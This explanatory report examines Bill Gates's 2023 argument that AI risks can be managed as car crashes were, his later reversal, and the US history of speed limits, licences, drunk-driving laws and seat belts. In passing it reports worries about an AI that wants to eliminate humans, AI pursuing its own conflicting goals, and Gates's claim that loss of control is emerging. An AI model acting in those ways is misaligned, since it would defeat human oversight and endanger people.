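# Bill Gates's comparison of AI with car safety in "The risks of AI are real but manageable" (2023)

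## What Gates argued in 2023 and what he says now

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft in 1975 and has worked full-time since 2008 on giving away the fortune he made there. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It had invested $13 billion by mid-2023, according to *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023).

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, posted on his blog on 11 July 2023, Gates argued that society can cope with the dangers of artificial intelligence because it coped with the dangers of earlier inventions. His opening example was the car. When crashes began, people made cars acceptably safe by writing rules rather than banning them, so we can expect the same of AI. This report calls that argument the car precedent. Three years later, Gates was telling readers that comparisons with past innovations are misleading.

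### The argument about cars

Gates opens the essay with questions that worried people ask: what happens to those who lose their jobs to a machine, whether AI could sway an election, and what if a future AI decides it doesn't need humans and wants to get rid of them. He called these fair questions and gave them all the same answer, that people had dealt with threats from new inventions before. They had lived through the arrival of cars, personal computers and the Internet, and had "come out better off in the end".

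Gates then compared AI with cars. Soon after the first automobiles, he wrote, there was a first crash, "But we didn't ban cars". Instead, people adopted "speed limits, safety standards, licensing requirements, drunk-driving laws" and "other rules of ...". He left seat belts off that list but mentioned them in the next paragraph, where he placed AI in "those uncertain times before speed limits and seat belts". He had already used the road as a metaphor in a March 2023 essay, which Stanton quoted in PC Gamer, where he wanted the world to establish "the rules of the road" for AI.

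Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A new technology, the car, brought a new danger.
2. Society answered with rules and did not ban the technology.
3. People ended up better off.
4. AI is now at the early stage that cars were at before those rules.
5. So society can manage the risks of AI.

Gates's claims about cars are historical, but he gave no date for any rule on his list, no count of deaths before or after it, and no indication of how long people waited between the first crash and the first seat belt. He also treated two different standards as one. Whether people are "better off" depends on both the convenience of driving and the deaths, while whether the risks are "manageable", the word in his title, depends only on the danger. A country can be far better off for having cars and still have a serious problem with crashes.

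It is harder to tell how much Gates meant to conclude, because some of his statements are stronger than others. On the weaker reading, rules for AI are possible and can work if governments act quickly. This fits his remark that "history shows that it's possible to solve the challenges created by new technologies", his warning that "we need to move fast", and his request that governments build up enough expertise to write informed laws. On the stronger reading, past success makes success likely this time. Gates saw "more reasons than not to be optimistic", and on jobs he saw "every reason to think" that people could reduce the disruption. The subheading, as copied by the blogger houuya in *Bill Gates, The risks of AI are real but manageable*, also favors the stronger reading: "The world has learned a lot about handling problems caused by breakthrough innovations." The essay's last sentence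 supports it most, giving "we have done it before" as the "best reason to believe that we can manage the risks".

Cars can support the weak reading fairly easily. One success is enough to show that a modern society can make a deadly and popular machine safer without outlawing it, and anyone who thinks rules for new technology are hopeless has to account for that success. The strong reading depends on AI being similar to cars. If rules worked on cars because of some feature that AI lacks, then their success is no reason to expect success with AI. A single large difference of this kind, usually called a disanalogy, could defeat the strong reading without affecting the weak one.

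### The five risks, and the one Gates left out

Gates discussed five risks: deepfakes and misinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, AI that inherits human biases and makes things up, and students who never learn to write because a machine does it for them. He did not mention cars again under any of these headings, and each time used the closest precedent instead. Email users had learned to suspect "Nigerian prince" scams, so he thought people could learn to distrust fake video, with help from software that detects it. Word processors had permanently changed office work without eliminating it. He expected AI to affect the labour market as much as the personal computer had, though less than the Industrial Revolution. Some maths teachers had feared the pocket calculator in the 1970s and 1980s, while others used it to focus on the thinking behind the arithmetic.

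Gates offered a precedent for every risk he discussed except bias and invented facts, which he trusted researchers to fix. He singled out OpenAI's work as promising and did not mention Microsoft's stake in the company.

The essay rests on several precedents, so a reader who rejects the one about cars must still answer the others. But of the inventions Gates mentioned, only cars and nuclear weapons put lives at risk on a large scale. The safety record of cars is therefore a much harder test of his optimism than the history of calculators or word processors, even though he gave it only a few lines.

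Gates made the nuclear comparison in his discussion of cyberattacks, where he also argued against a temporary halt to new AI developments. The best-known request for a halt was an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Gates argued that cybercriminals would not stop making new tools, and neither would people who want to use AI to design nuclear weapons or bioterror attacks, so defenders had to keep up. He also feared an arms race in which governments build ever more dangerous cyberweapons, and he wanted them to consider a global body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites on behalf of the United Nations system. He acknowledged that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons have faults, but credited them with preventing the all-out war that his generation had grown up fearing. He did not use the car comparison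 in either argument, and even in 2023 his precedent for managing rivalry between states was nuclear arms control.

He also limited the essay to risks "already present or soon" to arrive, and said he was not dealing with an AI "that can learn any subject or task". Such a system might be a decade or a century away. It might set its own goals, which might conflict with humanity's, and people would have to ask whether to build it at all. He thought these questions were profound but did not want them to crowd out the more immediate ones.

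This exclusion fits awkwardly with his opening, where an AI that wants to get rid of humans is one of three worries he raised, and the car precedent is part of his reply to all three. He excluded that worry a few paragraphs later. Given the limits he set, the 2023 argument does not cover existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Gates was not dismissing that risk. In May 2023 he had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

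The press treated the essay as reassuring. In TIME, Henshall's *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (2023) summarised the essay's five risks and repeated its advice to take comfort from history. MIT Technology Review's headline was that Gates "isn't too scared about AI". Pringle's article in Fortune quoted the sentence about cars, but its headline was about nuclear weapons.

### From "we have done it before" to "no guide for this one"

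Gates spoke very differently eighteen months later, in a January 2025 interview with Wired that investingLive excerpted in *Bill Gates says prior macro-economic analogies don't apply to AI* (2025). He said he "absolutely" believed that artificial general intelligence was coming in the next few years. He had left roughly this kind of AI out of the 2023 essay as possibly a century away. He said of people who compared AI to electricity, tractors or microcomputers that "they don't get it", because AI exceeds human ability, is "not bounded in any way" and is arriving very fast. He thought that looking back at earlier technological revolutions and concluding "OK, that all worked out" was "no guide for this one".

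The inference he mocked there is hard to distinguish from the one he ended with in 2023, when he cited personal computers and cars in the same sentence as proof that people can manage the risks of new technology. In 2023 he also expected AI's main effect on work over the next few years to be helping people do their jobs more efficiently. He now calls it "not a productivity aid for humans". These remarks rule out the strong reading of the car precedent as Gates's current view.

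Gates was still upbeat in his annual letter of January 2026, though he now qualified his optimism (Fortune, 2026). Those qualifications had become his main point by 26 August 2026, when he wrote in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026) that the turbulent AI era had arrived and that the world needed a plan. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the same piece, he gave two reasons why commentators underestimate AI. One is that the models still make mistakes, a problem he thinks researchers are fixing quickly. The other is that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading".

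The first of his two reasons for saying so was speed. American workers took several generations to move from farms to offices. Personal computers took about 20 years to change how people work (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). AI can spread much faster because it runs on devices and networks that people already have and because they can use it in ordinary language (Criminal Law Library Blog, *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era*, summarizing the essay).

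His other reason was that AI can substitute for human thinking. The shift away from farming created new jobs that needed human minds, but Gates now expects machines to do much of that kind of work. *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of a New York Times interview, quotes him calling the AI era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" while admitting that this was "a hell of a claim".

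Gates's line about misleading analogies is narrower than it sounds, because he was writing about the effects of past innovations, mostly on jobs, and about people who expect AI's effects to be small. The car comparison is about whether rules can reduce a danger once people have seen it. Someone could agree that no earlier machine did to office work what AI is about to do, and still think that licences and safety standards are the way to keep AI from killing people. The Wired remark is a stronger challenge to the car comparison, because there Gates objected to drawing confidence from past success, and that objection applies to cars as much as to tractors.

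Gates did not mention cars in the abridged essay or in the long extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio published in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026). In those texts he rejected this kind of comparison but did not name the car comparison, so it would be wrong to report that he has retracted the car passage.

Still, his warning about jobs bears directly on his comparison with cars. "Waiting until people are already displaced or underemployed will be too late", Gates wrote, and he wanted governments to start building institutions before disruption forces them into crisis mode. In his story about cars, the rules came after the first crash. This is learning from accidents, which means letting people use a technology, studying the harm, and then changing the product or the law to make it safer. Gates no longer thinks there is time for that,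 at least where jobs are concerned.

Since 2025 Gates has talked mostly about AI's effect on jobs, but he has other fears. He told the New York Times that a few people with access to advanced AI might be able to develop a new pathogen. He told GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, that loss of control over AI, which he had thought "would be many years from now", was already showing up. In 2023 he had left systems with goals of their own out of his argument from car safety because he considered them a distant prospect. If they are no longer distant, that argument now covers a smaller share of the risks, even if everything it says about cars is true.

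Gates still believes AI needs rules. He wants a tax on AI use and on robots, a class of jobs reserved by law for humans, and national bodies that can set priorities across government departments. He told the New York Times that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of AI systems that could help someone start a pandemic. He rejected the voluntary measures that the White House and the industry were drawing up, asking, "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" and answering, "No, thanks!" The Philadelphia Inquirer also printed his answer.

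Gates also still uses precedents, though some of them have changed. He said the international body he now has in mind would need elements of nuclear weapons inspections, international aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer, among other things. He had already used the nuclear model in 2023. The ozone agreements fit oddly with the car passage, since they work by phasing out and banning the chemicals that do the damage. He treats all of these as designs to borrow from, not as evidence that things will turn out well, which matches the weak reading of his 2023 argument. But he is much less optimistic now, and conceded that people may fairly doubt whether global institutions are capable of this.

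The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2026) disputes Gates's claim that this time is really different. In *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI*, a list of quick objections written the day after his new essay came out, she says economists are still asking whether generative AI is discontinuous with the Internet at all, and that there is "no evidence" so far that it is. If she is right, Gates gave up his old comparisons too readily. But she was reporting a European Central Bank researcher's talk about economic effects, and continuity with the Internet in that sense would not settle whether rules can contain an AI that helps to make a pathogen. Her own remedy, charging companies "a fortune" if they fail to make their products governable, maintainable and safe to use, is closer to the rules of the road than anything in Gates's new essay.

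## The rules on Gates's list and what they achieved

Gates listed his rules without dates or death counts, but American officials have recorded both. The usual US measure of road safety is the fatality rate, the number of road deaths per 100 million miles driven. It accounts for the growth in traffic, which matters because Americans now drive about sixty times as far in a year as they did in 1921.

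### How far the fatality rate fell

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has figures for every year since 1900. In FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), the entry for 1921 is 13,253 deaths over about 55 billion miles:

13,253 ÷ 55,027,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 24.08

The same calculation gives 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles for 1966, when 50,894 people died over 926 billion miles. For 2025, the latest full year, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and orders recalls, estimates that 36,640 people died over 3,324 billion miles. That rate, 1.10, is the second lowest on record, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

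At the 1966 rate of deaths per mile, about 183,000 people would have died over the miles driven in 2025 (33,238 × 5.50), five times the actual number. At the 1921 rate, about 800,000 would have died.

The car precedent looks very good on this measure but worse on the raw count of deaths. Slightly more people died on American roads in 2025 than in 1960, when 36,399 died, because people drove far more miles, even though each mile became much safer.

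### Rules for drivers

Connecticut passed the first state speed limit for motor vehicles on 21 May 1901, when the country had about 14,800 of them. The limit was 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 outside them, according to the statute as quoted in *Justifying Speed* (Mao 2012). The National Academies' *Managing Speeds* gives 8 for cities, which the statute contradicts. A model code for the states followed in 1926. By the late 1930s many states had general limits of 35 to 45, although cars could already reach 80 or more.

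The United States had no peacetime national speed limit until 1974, when Congress set one of 55 miles an hour to save oil after the 1973 embargo. Every state complied within three months. Deaths fell by about 9,000 that year, and a National Research Council committee credited the limit with 3,000 to 5,000 of them. According to the Transportation Research Board, the committee thought the limit was still saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year a decade later, even though most drivers were by then breaking it.

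Drivers disliked the limit. Congress loosened it in 1987 and repealed it in 1995, and most states then raised their own limits. In *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, Farmer (2019) compared fatality rates across states from 1993 to 2017, adjusting for unemployment, belt use and the share of young people. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum speed limit was associated with a fatality rate 8.5% higher on interstates and freeways and 2.8% higher on other roads. He estimated 36,760 extra deaths over the 25 years, or 3.8% of all road deaths in the period. He lacked consistent data on road improvements and safety campaigns, which also differed between states.

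Most of the studies Farmer reviews found that higher speed limits led to more deaths. An exception is a 1994 paper by Lave and Elias, who argued that higher limits on interstates let police move to more dangerous roads, and that the risk of death across all roads fell by 3 to 5%. If most of the studies are right, Americans had a rule that saved lives and gave up part of it for shorter journeys.

Massachusetts and Missouri were the first states to introduce driving licences, in 1903. Others followed slowly. According to *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), which covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 23 of the 51 had a licence law before 1930, another 23 passed one during the 1930s, and South Dakota was the last, in 1954.

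Early licences did not prove that their holders could drive. Rhode Island introduced the first general driving test in 1908. Missouri licensed drivers for 49 years before it tested them, and South Dakota was again the last state to act, introducing its test in 1959. FHWA's *Highway Statistics 2004* confirms South Dakota's dates for both licensing and testing.

The effect of licensing on deaths is much harder to establish than its dates. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, notes that the agency has no full set of estimates for rules about behaviour because there are generally no easy statistical methods for producing them. Licensing also spread over half a century in which roads, cars and drivers were all changing, so the large fall in the fatality rate over those years doesn't by itself show what effect licensing had.

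New Jersey banned drunk driving in 1906, but accounts usually name New York's 1910 law as the first, as Indiana Legal Archive's *Drunkenness* does. New Jersey's law forbade intoxicated people to drive, without setting an alcohol limit. Most states had a drunk-driving law by the mid-1930s.

Numerical limits on blood alcohol became widespread much later. During the 1980s, most states made it illegal to drive with 0.10 grams or more of alcohol per decilitre of blood, and all 50 had by 1997, according to Dang (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*. Only 16 had the stricter 0.08 limit by then, but every state had it by 2005. A minimum drinking age of 21 also took effect in every state in the 1980s.

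The share of drivers in fatal crashes with a blood alcohol level over 0.08 fell from 35% in 1982 to 20% in 1997, then levelled off. Dang used a statistical model of individual drivers to separate the causes. In her model, the share falls by 13.5 percentage points by 1998. Changes in who was driving, with fewer young adults and more women, account for 7.5 of those points, the new laws for 5.5 and lower alcohol consumption for 0.5.

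So the laws account for about two-fifths of the improvement. Dang could not measure the effect of police enforcement or of campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving, and she accepts that the figure for laws probably includes some of it. Crashes involving a driver over 0.08 still killed 11,904 people in 2024, 30% of all road deaths, according to the National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*.

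### Rules for cars, and for wearing seat belts

A vehicle safety standard is a legal requirement for how manufacturers build cars, not how people drive them. After a political fight, Congress gave the federal government power to set these standards in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, and the first ones took effect on 1 January 1968. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the main features the government required in those years: seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy when the driver hits it, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel.

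Some manufacturers had offered factory-fitted lap belts since 1956 and improved their door locks throughout the 1960s, and some states had required belts before the federal government did. The federal standards put the equipment into every new car, but they did not change the cars already on the road, many of which were still running in the mid-1970s.

People also didn't wear their seat belts. Kahane estimates that all vehicle safety technology together saved about 4,000 lives in 1978, and the figure stayed near that level for six years while belt use declined. In 1984, New York passed the first law requiring people to wear seat belts. Other states followed quickly, and Kahane's estimate of lives saved rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988. This was the only abrupt improvement in vehicle safety that he found in half a century, and it came mostly from people wearing belts their cars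 already had.

| Rule | First adoption | General adoption | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1901 | 1974 for a limit covering every state; many had their own by the late 1930s | 73 |
| Driving licence | 1903 | 1954 | 51 |
| Driving test | 1908 | 1959 | 51 |
| Drunk-driving law | 1906 for a ban | By 1997 for a 0.10 limit in all 50 states | About 90 |
| Vehicle safety standards | 1966 Act | 1968, for new cars | 2 |
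| Belt-use law | 1984 | Late 1980s, in many states | About 4 |

Connecticut's speed limit came 67 years before the federal seat belt standard, and more than 1.5 million Americans died on the roads in between. Gates treated the arrival of speed limits and seat belts as one moment.

### How much of the fall the rules explain

The fatality rate fell by 77% in the 45 years from 1921 to 1966, and by 80% in the 59 years from 1966 to 2025. It fell slightly faster before the federal government began regulating car design (about 3.2% a year) than afterwards (about 2.7%).

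This is a problem for anyone who credits the 1966 Act with most of the improvement, but less so for Gates, since speed limits, licences and drunk-driving bans are all on his list and were all spreading before 1966. But cars, roads and drivers were changing too. Manufacturers introduced enclosed metal bodies, hydraulic brakes, safety glass and electric headlamps, none of which NHTSA has evaluated, and states began building limited-access highways in 1937. Drivers also became more experienced. Registered vehicles rose from under half a million in 1910 to 10.5 million in 1921, so most drivers in 1921 can't have been driving for long.

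The earlier fall might not have continued by itself. The death rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, and yearly deaths went up by 40%, probably in part because the large post-war generation was reaching driving age.

Kahane made a much more careful estimate for the years since 1960. He started with the deaths in NHTSA's records and estimated how many more people would have died if their vehicles had lacked each piece of safety equipment. He took the effectiveness of each piece from earlier NHTSA studies, which mostly compared vehicles built just before and just after manufacturers added it.

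Kahane's example begins with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars of 1960 design. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut these deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if everyone wears them, cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags cut that by another 25.3%, to 381. Working backward, if 381 drivers actually died in modern cars, the model implies that the equipment saved 619 others. Kahane did this calculation for every year and type of crash, extending the model to cover the years before 1975, when detailed records begin.

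Kahane concluded that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts saved 329,715 of them, or 54%. Steering columns came second with about 80,000, and air bags saved about 43,000. The seat belts' share depends partly on his method. He removed the newest equipment first in his calculation, and a different order could divide the same total differently.

The total also includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it, and by improvements that no standard ever required, so it doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone. Kahane admits that it takes "a leap of faith" to count survivors whom nobody can identify. He adds that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

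His comparison of vehicle improvements and belt use with all other changes is more useful for judging the car precedent. The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Better vehicles and greater belt use alone would have cut it to 44% of its 1960 level, and all other changes alone would have cut it to 43%. Multiplying the two gives the 19% that remained. The other changes include safer roads, better emergency medicine, an older driving population, the move to cities, drunk-driving laws and speed limits. Better vehicles and belt use therefore account for about half of the decline, and rules on Gates's list also account for some unknown part of the other half.

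By 1975 the fatality rate for all road users was 38% below its 1966 level, but vehicle technology had cut the risk to occupants by less than 10% since 1960. Kahane attributes most of the early gain to the post-war generation growing out of its most dangerous years, new interstates, more women driving and, towards the end, the energy crisis and the 55 mph speed limit. Vehicle technology made the larger difference after 1983. Someone judging the 1966 Act on its first decade could easily have overestimated its effect by crediting it with the whole fall in the fatality rate, or underestimated it by assuming the gains from vehicle technology would stay small.

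### Peltzman's objection

Kahane's total depends on the assumption that people would have driven the same way without the equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption in 1975. He argued that drivers accept some danger in exchange for arriving sooner, so they take more risks when equipment makes a crash less deadly for them. By his argument, this puts pedestrians and cyclists in more danger, because the traffic around them becomes riskier and a padded dashboard doesn't protect them.

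Peltzman examined national trends in deaths, allowing for economic and other conditions. He was most confident in his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that extra deaths outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. He was more cautious about why this happened, and the abstract of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, calls the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

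Peltzman's timing was unlucky. Kahane estimates that 2,226 lives were saved in 1972, a year when 55,600 people died. A saving of about 4% is hard to detect in a national total that could move by 3% from year to year for other reasons, so Peltzman might well have found no effect even if the standards were working as intended.

Robertson (1977) replied in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) provided a better test, using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Per mile, far fewer occupants died in cars built to the federal standards than in other cars. These cars also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians and cyclists, although Peltzman's theory implied that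 they would kill more.

The 1981 study estimated that the standards had prevented some 37,000 deaths. Kahane's figures for 1975 to 1978 add up to about 14,000, so even researchers who agree that the standards worked can differ widely on how many lives they saved. The argument also continued for years, and Graham and Garber's *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (1984) reported that many researchers believed the standards had failed to save lives.

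The effects of belt-use laws are easier to measure than those of the federal standards. The standards applied to new cars nationwide at once, leaving no states without them for comparison, while states adopted belt-use laws in different years. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used these differences in timing in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. The benefit was considerably smaller than NHTSA's estimates implied, so Kahane's figure for seat belts may be too high even if Peltzman was wrong to blame careless driving.

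## How crashes led to rules, and what the process required

Gates went from the first car crash to speed limits and safety standards in two consecutive sentences. In the United States, getting from crashes to rules required people to count the crashes, agree on their causes, find a remedy, test it and get a law passed. Then the courts and the public had to accept the law. The process stalled at nearly every step, sometimes for decades.

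### Who was to blame

Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, estimates that traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Car groups volunteered to collect accident reports from newspapers because they wanted to influence who was blamed, according to Discovering Urbanism (2009), a blog that summarised Norton's research.

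At first most city people blamed motorists for crashes. They thought the street was for everyone, including children at play, and held a driver who went faster than a horse responsible for whatever he hit. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* shows that judges, juries, police and newspapers mostly agreed. A New York traffic judge said in 1923, "Nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all."

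The obvious remedy was to slow cars down. States already had low speed limits for cities (the median was 10 miles an hour in 1906), but police could hardly enforce them, so some people wanted cars to have governors, devices that stop a vehicle from going above a set speed. In a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs wanted their cities to require governors and 161 did not.

In 1923, Cincinnati voted on a local law that would have required every car in the city to have a governor limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Petitions for the law had gathered 42,000 signatures, from more than a tenth of the population. According to Cincinnati Magazine, supporters spent $1,392.66, all of it from one manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915, and opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors. The opponents bought full-page advertisements warning that the law "builds a wall around the city".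 The law lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, with a third as many votes in favor as it had signatures.

Money helped the opponents, but their objections also had merit. Cars came into Cincinnati from elsewhere, and one city was badly placed to decide how manufacturers should build them. A speed governor also did nothing to slow a driver who shifted into neutral and coasted downhill.

The car industry won the vote but was frightened by it. Norton argues that Cincinnati, more than any other experience, taught the industry that it had to fight for the car's place in the city. Some of its leaders had already started. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, wanted city people to accept that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon". His side used the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country bumpkin, for anyone who crossed a street in the middle of the block. Boy Scouts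 handed out cards telling offenders that they were jaywalking. At a New York safety parade, a slow Model T repeatedly hit a clown playing a jaywalker.

By 1930 most people accepted, gladly or not, that streets were mainly for cars. Teaching pedestrians to look before they crossed may well have saved some of them, but it also reduced the pressure on carmakers and drivers.

### From careless people to dangerous cars

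While safety campaigners blamed crashes on careless pedestrians and drivers, they had little to offer except education and policing. A different approach was to study what injures people during a crash. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, studied survivors of falls from great heights. He concluded in 1942 that survival depended largely on how the force of impact was spread over the body and over time. This implied that engineers could make crashes less deadly by changing the inside of the car, regardless of who caused them. William Haddon, a physician, treated road injuries as a public health problem, with chances to intervene before, during and after a crash. In 1966 he became the first head of the federal agency that grew into NHTSA.

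According to Mashaw and Harfst's history of the agency, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the reformers of 1966 assumed that drivers would go on misbehaving and that safety did not sell. They concluded that government would have to make manufacturers build cars that protected people in a crash.

A scandal helped to turn this thinking into law. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay on the Third Bit blog, summarises the story. In the autumn of 1965 Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused General Motors of selling cars it knew were dangerous. His main example was the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension, he argued, made it prone to roll over. General Motors hired private detectives, who followed Nader, asked his acquaintances about his sex life and politics, and arranged for women to approach him to try to trap him. The company's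 president had to apologise before a Senate committee, and the publicity led many people to buy the book.

Congress passed the 1966 Act unanimously. Besides Nader, Mashaw and Harfst credit the egalitarian politics of the time and the confidence in engineering that came with the race to the moon. The Act put the car industry, then the largest in the country, under federal safety regulation for the first time. It required standards to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety, and it treated cost as secondary. It also let the agency demand equipment that manufacturers had no plans to develop.

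The first standards came quickly because Congress had told the agency to base them on existing ones. For the most part, the law spread safety technologies that were already in use. NHTSA later linked 18 life-saving technologies in passenger cars to its standards. All 18 had appeared in some cars before a standard required them, and 14 were in at least half of new cars by the time the requirement took effect.

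### The interlock, the air bag and the courts

The agency had much more trouble when it asked for something new. Because few people wore their seat belts, it proposed in 1969 to require "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. The two main kinds were air bags and automatic belts, which were attached to the door and closed around the passenger. By 1972 the rule required them in the front seats of every car built after August 1975. Until then, manufacturers could instead install ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until people buckled up.

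NHTSA had not wanted the interlock. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, championed it, and it went into the proposed rule after Ford officials met President Nixon. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted the case for passive restraints but found that the method for testing them was not objective enough. The ruling delayed air bags and automatic belts but not the interlock, so most manufacturers put interlocks in their 1974 models.

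Drivers hated seat belt interlocks, which kept a car from starting if belts were unfastened, and many complained to Congress. Safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but before the end of 1974 Congress had forbidden any standard that required or allowed them. It also banned belt warning buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. A decade later, states began fining people for not wearing seat belts. Americans accepted these laws more readily than the interlocks, and the laws lasted.

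The passive-restraint rule then changed with almost every new Secretary of Transportation. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices about it. William Coleman suspended the requirement in 1976 because he expected the public to resist it, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. Brock Adams dropped the trial a few months later and brought the requirement back, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. Andrew Lewis reopened the question in 1981, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, and NHTSA withdrew the rule.

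The agency still believed that the technology worked. But it had expected air bags in 60% of new cars, and manufacturers now planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of them. People could easily detach most of those belts and leave them off permanently, so NHTSA concluded that the rule might cost $1 billion and save hardly anyone. Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court decided for them in 1983. Justice White wrote that the agency had not properly explained why it changed its position, and that it had to reconsider the matter or keep the standard. The appeals court had already pointed out that NHTSA never considered simply requiring air bags.

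The government issued a new version of the rule in 1984, after what the U.S. Department of Justice described as nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. Manufacturers had four years from September 1986 to phase it in. The rule took about two decades from first proposal to full effect, even though the agency had the legal power to act and an estimate published in 1980 that the equipment would save 9,000 lives a year.

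The State Farm decision saved a safety rule, but courts had often ruled against new ones. By Mashaw and Harfst's count, NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible. The agency couldn't easily supply it for equipment that few cars had, and manufacturers could sue before anyone had tried to comply.

Recalls were far easier to impose than standards. Courts let NHTSA order one if a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, without proof that anyone had been hurt. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80, while no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. Mashaw and Harfst consider this a poor trade, since broken parts cause few crashes. A 2008 government survey attributed only 130 of 5,471 crashes to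 the vehicle's condition. When NHTSA returned to writing standards after 2000, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, disputes this account. He told a congressional subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial number of rules and that its court cases had not caused an increase in recalls. But by his own figures, the agency issued 49 final rules a year in 1967–76 and 19 a year in the following decade, so at least the early slowdown seems real.

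### Places that did ban cars

Gates's statement that "we didn't ban cars" is true of the United States as a whole, but some other places banned them for years.

The government of Graubünden, a mountainous Swiss canton, closed all its roads to cars on 24 August 1900 after complaints about their speed, noise and smell. Voters confirmed the ban in 1907. The canton held nine votes on the ban before it ended on 21 June 1925 (Landwehr, 2024, *Graubünden*). Local communities had to maintain the gravel roads, while the first motorists were wealthy visitors whose cars covered everyone else in dust. Opinion shifted when the First World War made horses scarce, and again after 1919, when a motor bus cut nearly three hours from the journey between Reichenau and Flims.

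Prince Edward Island, in Canada, banned cars in 1908, when it had seven. The provincial government allowed them back on three days a week in 1913. An estimated 90% of voters in a plebiscite that summer wanted to keep the ban, but the government let districts open their roads one at a time. Some motorists had to use horses to tow their cars across districts that were still closed. The last restrictions ended in 1919.

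Bermuda's ban also dates from 1908 and lasted much longer. Livery stable owners supported it, as did prominent tourists, including Mark Twain and Woodrow Wilson, who signed a petition. Commuters from St. George's to Hamilton faced a carriage ride of at least two hours, according to Horn (2021) in *Island's 'rapid transit' system went from a troubled start*. The colony built a railway instead, which opened in 1931. Military vehicles arrived with the Second World War, and afterwards the Assembly voted two to one to admit private cars, Time reported. They have been legal since August 1946, though a household may normally have only one, according to The Royal Gazette.

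So a ban was a real option, and people voted for one more than once. But these were small places with few cars, and all three dropped their bans. They did so largely for reasons other than safety: people wanted to get to work, catch a bus or keep the tourists coming. Graubünden now has the most cars per person in Switzerland, according to Steiner (2025) in *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive*.

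### "Better off in the end"

The end of these bans is good evidence that cars improved people's lives, because the people who lifted the bans knew what life without cars was like. White wrote in the first sentence of the State Farm opinion that cars gave Americans "unprecedented freedom to travel" but "exacted a high price".

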